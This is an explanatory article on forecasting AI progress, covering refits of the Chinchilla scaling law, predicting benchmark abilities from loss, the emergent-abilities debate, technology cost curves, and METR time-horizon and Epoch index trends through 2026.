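At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. They also halve the predicted loss penalty for how GPT-3 split its compute between parameters and tokens. The predicted loss is now 2.009 for GPT-3 as trained and 1.992 at 20 tokens per parameter, a difference of 0.8%. A model with the better split would match GPT-3 using about 61% of its compute, rather than the 45% implied by the published constants.

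Besiroglu and colleagues also doubted the reported interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Their own interval was about 50 times wider, and they calculated that an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would require about 600,000 training runs. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors, replied that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the best fit. It had also stopped early on each resampled data set, so the constants barely changed from one set to the next and appeared very certain. Rounding made the printed formula even less accurate, because writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

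*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the analysis with a more precise reading of the graph. It finds a central exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide, in agreement with Besiroglu and colleagues. It also shows that starting each resampled fit from the finished fit, a common shortcut, produces an interval as narrow as the published one.

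The corrected interval is still wide at larger scale. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter are consistent with the data. At 10²⁶ operations, this range extends from a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one with about 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens.

### Later checks of the rule

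The parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper are ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that these counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter each time.

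They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding a constant made the ratio change with the budget. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the count for the smallest model but raises the count for a 16-billion-parameter model by only 0.25%, so the error changes the slope of the curve. Leaving out the embedding parameters has the same kind of effect.

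Other papers examine the methods themselves. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that fitting parabolas to the valleys gives systematically biased results when a valley is lopsided or the tested sizes are not centred on its lowest point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the two-variable formula fits Hoffmann's data less well than statistical methods that assume no particular formula. Those methods still imply best splits close to the formula's, so the exponent of about 0.5 has held up better than the formula, which one of the three Chinchilla methods used to derive it.

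The figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends more on the training recipe. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal for models trained on the Pile, a different data set from Hoffmann's. For the Pythia models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates 60 plus or minus 38, which is too uncertain to tell us much. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best ratio changes with the tokeniser, while the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant. If a new tokeniser fitted 25% more text into each token, 20 tokens per parameter would become 16. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of 20 to train its models but warns that the figure came from a different model family, optimiser, tokeniser and mixture of data.

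A developer who trains every small run on 20 tokens per parameter also can't use those runs to check the rule. D is then always 20N, so the fit can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that small runs should cover a range of ratios.

### Why developers train past 20 tokens per parameter

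*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the ratios of 257 models from their developers' reports. The median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. (These figures leave out mixture-of-experts models.)

These developers' choices are consistent with the scaling law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model also saves compute each time somebody uses it, since the compute per token is proportional to N.

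The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.992 for the 51-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 example. It predicts that a model half that size would reach the same loss if trained on about 2.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 29% more compute, but running it takes half as much per token. Once users have run about 1.8 trillion tokens through it, the smaller model has used less compute for training and use combined. More training text reduces only the data term of the formula, so the formula implies that a model with fewer than about 8 billion parameters could never reach a loss of 1.992, however long it trained.

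### Whether a theory would have prevented the error

Kaplan and colleagues' mistake in 2020 was largely a measurement error. The form of their law was usable but a fitted constant was wrong, as in one explanation of the 1593 error for Mars. Correcting the constant required knowing how many operations the last layer performs and how long the warm-up can be for a small model, neither of which depends on why loss follows a power law. Their paper lists the last layer's operations in a table but leaves them out of the total.

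A rough theory could have raised doubts about 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues cite mathematical results that suggest an exponent of one half for both the parameter term and the text term. Equal exponents imply that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues measured. The same results would have predicted the loss poorly, though. With an exponent of one half, ten times more text would reduce the text term by 68%, whereas the published fit gives 48%. One of the results applies only to networks with two layers, and the other is a limit on how fast the loss can fall. Porian and colleagues mention two theoretical studies from 2024 that derive a split exponent of 0.5 in simplified settings, but Hoffmann and colleagues had already measured it.

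Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a conflict between their own laws, which was another warning. To avoid overfitting, data had to grow with model size as N^0.74. Since model size grew with compute as C^0.73, data should have grown as C^0.54, twice the exponent for data in the allocation rule.

Better experiments would have been enough, and they would have needed little compute. Hoffmann's two comparison runs at 10²¹ operations together used less than 1% of GPT-3's training compute. But the refitted formula puts the difference between their losses at only about 0.4%, which badly chosen settings could easily hide. A theory of how settings should change with a network's width would have helped. So would larger test models, since the last layer, the warm-up and the tuning all matter less as models grow.

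Pearce and Song found the counting error mainly by algebra, using only published information, and trained their tiny models afterwards as a check. But they started from Hoffmann's fitted law, so nobody could have found the error this way in 2020.

The 2022 rule may also need correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted the lower, middle and upper thirds of their compute range separately. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at the largest budgets, and they warned that their rule might still overestimate it.

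## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

A developer who has forecast a model's loss to within 0.2% still doesn't know whether the model will write a working program or pass an exam. Most of the tokens that count towards the loss have little to do with any one task. For example, a model that gets better at spelling surnames lowers its loss without getting better at arithmetic. Forecasting abilities therefore means extending a fitted law to a quantity that wasn't used to fit it. Ptolemy's model failed at such an extension when Galileo observed the phases of Venus.

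### The two-step method

Developers usually bridge the gap with a second fitted curve. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning web text for training, describes the procedure. Researchers first fit a scaling law to the losses of a series of small models. They then plot each model's test score against its loss and fit an S-shaped curve. To forecast a large model's score, they read the score for its predicted loss off the S-shaped curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write this curve as

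y = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the loss and y is the share of correct answers. The constant b is the score from guessing, and a + b is the curve's upper limit. L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets the steepness. The value of k is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

In this example, a test has four options per question, so b = 0.25, and the other values are a = 0.70, L₀ = 2.0 and k = −10. The table shows how overestimating the loss changes the forecast score.

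| True loss | True score | Forecast if the predicted loss is 1% too high | Forecast if it is 8% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 25.2% | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% |
| 1.6 | 93.7% | 93.5% | 90.7% |

An error of 1% in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score of a model that performs near chance or near the maximum. In the middle, where the curve is steepest, the same error changes the predicted score by 3.5 percentage points. An error of 8%, typical of the forecasts for repeated data, changes it by 23 points there.

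The S-shaped curve is also hard to fit using only small models. If all of them have losses above 2.6, their true scores lie within 0.2 points of 25%. The random error on a test with 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so their scores contain almost no information about where the rise begins or how steep it is.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using loss, and includes only models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. It used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 points. This is a good result, but the extrapolation is short and the method needs models that already do better than guessing.

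### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer right | Fifty-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

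Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies the score on fifty-token answers by about 15. Someone who saw only those scores might think the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

The same thing happens when loss follows an exact power law. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model's average loss on those tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A model that samples tokens from its own probabilities gets all ten right with probability e^(−10 × loss), which is 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29% for the four models. On a test with 100 such questions, the two smaller models would probably score zero or close to it. The negative logarithm of the probability of a correct answer halves at every step, so it also follows a power law. A forecaster could extrapolate it if the test were large enough to record the small models' rare successes.

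### The dispute over abrupt abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for example, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers when trained with about 2 × 10²² operations.

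The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing when shown one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later did better than guessing without a major change of architecture. The flat trend had misled experts about both the cause of the failure and the next result.

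Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jumps. They rescored the GPT models' arithmetic by token edit distance, which gives partial credit for a nearly correct answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also made abrupt "abilities" appear in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

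Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They also couldn't tell from the smoothly falling loss at what scale the score would rise.

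Later work has mostly found the reply right about long exact answers but too sweeping. Partial credit can reward the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they are the same edit distance from 21, although 22 is numerically much closer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, but correlated little with the share of words that models got exactly right.

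Some jumps also remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two sets of exam questions, MMLU (on which Chinchilla beat Gopher) and C-Eval. On both, the probability that models assigned to the correct option, like accuracy, began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold.

Random variation between training runs can also make abilities hard to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs, and tested them on lengths not seen in training. The results fell into two clusters, even when exact match was replaced with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token. For such a task, estimating the probability that a given run ends up in the better cluster is more useful than predicting a single score.

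### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. It would now get the question wrong, even though it predicts the right answer better than the smaller model did.

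In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on five model families and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the listed options, and it fell further when they converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores.

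The Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, didn't restore the lost predictability, so a smoother metric is not enough on these tests. A forecaster also has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, and the study suggests that researchers might find scaling laws for this too.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

The report in which OpenAI described its forecast of GPT-4's loss also contains one of the few public forecasts of an ability. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. Averaging over a group of problems, OpenAI fitted

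−mean(log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. This is the same kind of power law as in the ten-token calculation. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It graphs only the forecast for the third-easiest group, which it describes as very accurate, and says the other forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

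OpenAI limited the forecast to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because pass rates close to zero are too hard to measure. The forecast is also of the mean logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 1% have the same mean logarithm as two with 9.5% each, but their average pass rate is 45.5% rather than 9.5%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity.

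The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad bet, even if it happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the prompt first shows examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, then asks about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model can easily learn from such examples to judge bets by their outcome. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and the smaller models' scores did not indicate at what scale this would happen.

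### How often test scores follow a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed a simple curve of the form y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score and x is the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, depending on the task, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

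The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and one set of models, and it depends on how regularity is defined. An S-shaped curve fits the tasks with abrupt rises better, so the two-step method could describe them, but it could not easily predict the rise from models below it. Some missing trends also come from the choice of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second study whose models covered a narrow range of losses. The trend was clearer in the first study, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods might overcome the difficulties.

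Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to choose a text on which to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training sets on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one looked better if they measured loss on web text and the other if they measured it on computer code. The curve from loss to score therefore depends on the training data, and a developer who changes the data has to fit the curve again.

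The relation between loss and ability is much steadier when the training data is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that, under this condition, models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also found that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve of score against loss. But that curve shows average accuracy over five tests, and an average can change smoothly even when the individual scores do not. For harder tests, on which small models score close to zero, the study measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. That measure is also a loss, so a forecast of it still has to be converted into a score.

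### Forecasts without a fixed formula

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster can let a neural network learn the shapes of the curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho did this with two colleagues in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, training a small network on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks at many checkpoints. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores.

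The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the S-shaped curve's 3.56. Given two training runs, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss, which was an advantage in this comparison. But the curve didn't use the new run's early scores, and a network that used only those scores, without any losses, achieved about 90% of the improvement. An older forecasting network also used the early scores but was trained on artificial curves, and it did only about as well as the S-shaped curve. Training on records of real runs therefore seems to matter.

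The method is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it can't replace a forecast made before training, because the developer has to pay for a fifth of the run first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has the same limitation. It predicts a model's final accuracy from checkpoints covering about the first eighteenth of its training, and finds that task-specific measures predict better than overall loss or compute.

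### Whether claims about abilities can be refuted

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that loss falls as a power of compute. It is falsifiable, because the loss might stop falling, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower loss brings greater ability. The strong hypothesis holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a supporter can always expect them from the next one.

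The weak hypothesis is a little harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest, because testing it requires somebody to state the floor, the exponent and the training recipe in advance. Claims about abilities can also be specified in advance. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast named a task, a model and a measure of success before the result existed, and it was wrong for the easiest group of problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for forecasts of this kind, and recommend that researchers register their predictions and use several metrics.

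Their argument still applies to abilities that small models show no sign of. OpenAI excluded the problems that its small models couldn't solve, and the direct fit of accuracy to compute excluded models that scored close to chance, so neither forecast tests the strong hypothesis. A successful forecast of a new ability wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because emergent abilities are usually defined as unpredictable, and a predicted ability would no longer count as emergent.

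Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question whether the tests measure abilities at all. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that the parts measure something in common. Language models' results lack this pattern, so an IQ score for a model may mean very little. An accurate forecast of a model's test score may also mean little if nobody has shown what the test measures in a model. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would write short functions correctly, but a customer who wanted to know whether it could maintain a large program would have needed other evidence.

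## Trends over calendar time in technology costs and AI task length

A neural scaling law relates loss to inputs that a developer can vary one at a time. Many public forecasts about AI instead extend a trend over calendar time, which can't be varied separately from everything else. Such a trend reflects many causes, including spending, cheaper hardware and better methods. It continues only if those causes, or others that replace them, together sustain the same pace. Moore's law continued in this way after Dennard scaling ended, but the trend in clock speeds stopped.

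A trend over time is easy to use because a forecaster always knows the date. Researchers have tested how well such trends predicted the costs of dozens of technologies.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law is a power law, y = B·x^(−w), where y is the cost of one unit and x is cumulative production. The price of solar panels, for example, falls by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. This corresponds to a w of 0.32, and ten doublings would cut the price by 89%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

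In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a price that falls 20% per doubling also falls about 7% a year. The forecasts differ if the growth rate of production changes. If the doubling time rose to six years, Wright's law would predict a 36% fall in price over the next twelve years, while Moore's law would still predict a 59% fall.

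### A backtest on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting technology costs by hindcasting. The researchers fitted each formula to the data up to a given past year, then used it to forecast later costs. Their data covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, for 10 to 39 years each.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance |
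|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fits, but large and inconsistent forecast errors |

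Nagy and his co-authors dropped the Nordhaus formula and analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five, measuring each error in base-10 logarithms. The square root of the error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With values near the middle of these ranges, a forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. The smallest and largest growth rates give twenty-year factors of 2.6 and 3.4. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than those between formulas, so a forecaster gains little by choosing the best formula.

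Wright's narrow win also depended on information a real forecaster lacks. The test scored its predictions at the production levels manufacturers actually reached, but anyone using it to forecast a future year must first forecast production. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two laws performed so similarly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

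The choice between the laws matters more to someone who wants to change the trend. A government that subsidises solar panels will make them cheaper under Wright's law but not under Moore's. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of production in the Second World War, when military demand raised output. The study indicates that higher demand lowered prices, yet a simple exponential trend predicted them about as well. A formula that omits the cause can therefore forecast well without helping anyone decide what to do.

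### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, so the cost has no fixed trend line to return to. To forecast τ years ahead, they averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average from the latest cost. The expected squared error is

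K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and extrapolating it over τ years multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, and the second is larger at longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond tested the rule with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Each hindcast used only five past changes and extended up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the rule predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed the excess to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and chose the strength of the carry-over to match the errors. Estimates from individual technologies suggested a much weaker carry-over on average. Beyond eleven years,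 there was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

The sample probably makes the method look better than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which technologies to exclude.

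Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 years of data gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30 per watt. The rule gives a squared error of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.293, and so a standard deviation of 0.54. The 95% range is $0.10 to $0.87, which the carry-over widens to $0.07 to $1.26.

Baumgärtner and Farmer put the module cost in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or a little less in 2013 dollars, so the forecast was slightly too high. One result near the middle of such a wide range is weak evidence of whether the width is right. The evidence for the width comes from the hindcasts.

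### When one component stops falling

A technology's total cost can follow a smooth trend even when its components follow different ones. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the average of the other costs has not fallen in almost three decades. If each were half of the total, a 4% fall in turbine costs would lower the total by 2% in the first year, and by less in every later year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of $35.

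They suggest a physical reason. Manufacturers cut the cost of wind power partly by building larger turbines, which are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and their installation costs have fallen along with panel costs, so under Moore's law solar electricity could reach $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. At their recent growth rates, wind and solar would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law and plausible scenarios for this slowdown, the 2050 forecast for solar rises to $12 to $15.

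Statistical trends have also performed well compared with more elaborate methods. The economic models used in climate policy substantially overestimated the future cost of renewables, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend over time in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work unattended.

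Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. With β = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. This matches *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which puts the 80% horizon about two doublings behind the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would thus be 80% reliable only on tasks of about 3 hours.

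Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that, if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI systems could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Their data covered about six years, so if Farmer and Lafond's rule applied, uncertainty about the growth rate would contribute almost as much to the error of a five-year forecast as all the new shocks in those five years combined.

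### What the trend implied for 2026

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The table extends that figure at two speeds.

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 4.9 hours | 10.4 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| September 2026 | 9.9 hours | 35 hours | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

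The faster trend was much closer both times, but the February estimate is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to tell how much more the model could do. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

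In January 2026, METR began measuring with a larger set of tasks and new software for running them, but it did not re-estimate models from before 2023. When METR (2026) combined the old and new estimates, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, or about 6.4 months, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well. A single line through the whole series can hide a recent change in slope. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth among models from 2024 on was about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

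Estimates above 16 hours were also unreliable, because no task in the original set took people longer than that. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR in leaving models with such estimates out of its fitted trend. This can bias the slope downwards, since it removes models that METR overestimated and keeps those it underestimated.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Their lengths are estimates of how long people would need, so the latest data points depend partly on how accurate those estimates are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information.

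### Whether the tasks represent real work

A trend can be steady even when it is unclear what it measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, though the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR took its human times from a very small, biased sample of people. The tasks also have to be scored automatically, which excludes most work that requires judgement.

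METR's November tests support part of this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. The task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart implied. This result is closer to what an employer wants to know than METR's measurements are, but it covers only four months. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. So far, METR's trend has predicted METR's later measurements better than it has predicted performance at work.

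### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 points in the next 21.

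The index therefore supports the view that progress sped up around 2024. Growth has stayed close to 15 points a year since then, so the index shows little sign of a further acceleration in 2026. Points on the index do not translate directly into hours of work. The two series also include many of the same models and both rely on tests with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

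### Forecasting the inputs separately

A forecaster can split the trend in AI into components, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did with the cost of wind power. The usual components are spending, compute per dollar, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from less compute. The forecaster projects each one, multiplies the projections to get effective compute, and uses a fitted curve to convert that into ability. This approach is partly mechanistic because it breaks the trend into causes, but the projections and the final curve are still fitted regularities.

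Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that each year spending triples, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, and better algorithms halve the compute needed. Effective compute then grows 8.4 times a year, and slightly more than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from spending. A developer that spends $10 billion this year would have to spend $2.4 trillion five years from now. Separating the trend into its inputs shows which one could run short, which can't be seen from the overall trend alone.

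The forecaster then has to decide how the components affect one another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so algorithmic progress must slow along with compute. In the invented example, the horizon doubles every seven months until spending stops growing. The doubling time then rises to about 14 months if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, or to about 30 months if they slow in proportion to compute.

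Researchers can hardly use past data to choose between these assumptions, because spending has grown at the same time as hardware and algorithms have improved. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Nordhaus formula, which was meant to separate the effects of time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly. Wind power is an easier case, since turbines and installation have separate prices. Algorithmic progress has no price, so researchers infer it from how much more models have improved than compute alone would explain.

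### Forecasts of slower and faster progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts delays in the growth of AI time horizons because OpenAI's projections of its compute spending imply slower compute growth up to 2030. The delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability. The 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon, so more of its remaining growth happens after the slowdown begins.

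The LessWrong post expects a slowdown for a different reason. Developers have recently put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. Raising reinforcement learning's share of the budget from 1% to 10% gives it ten times more compute without extra spending, but a share of 50% can at most double. The post therefore expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the share is sizeable. Its median forecast still puts artificial general intelligence only three years away. The figure of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

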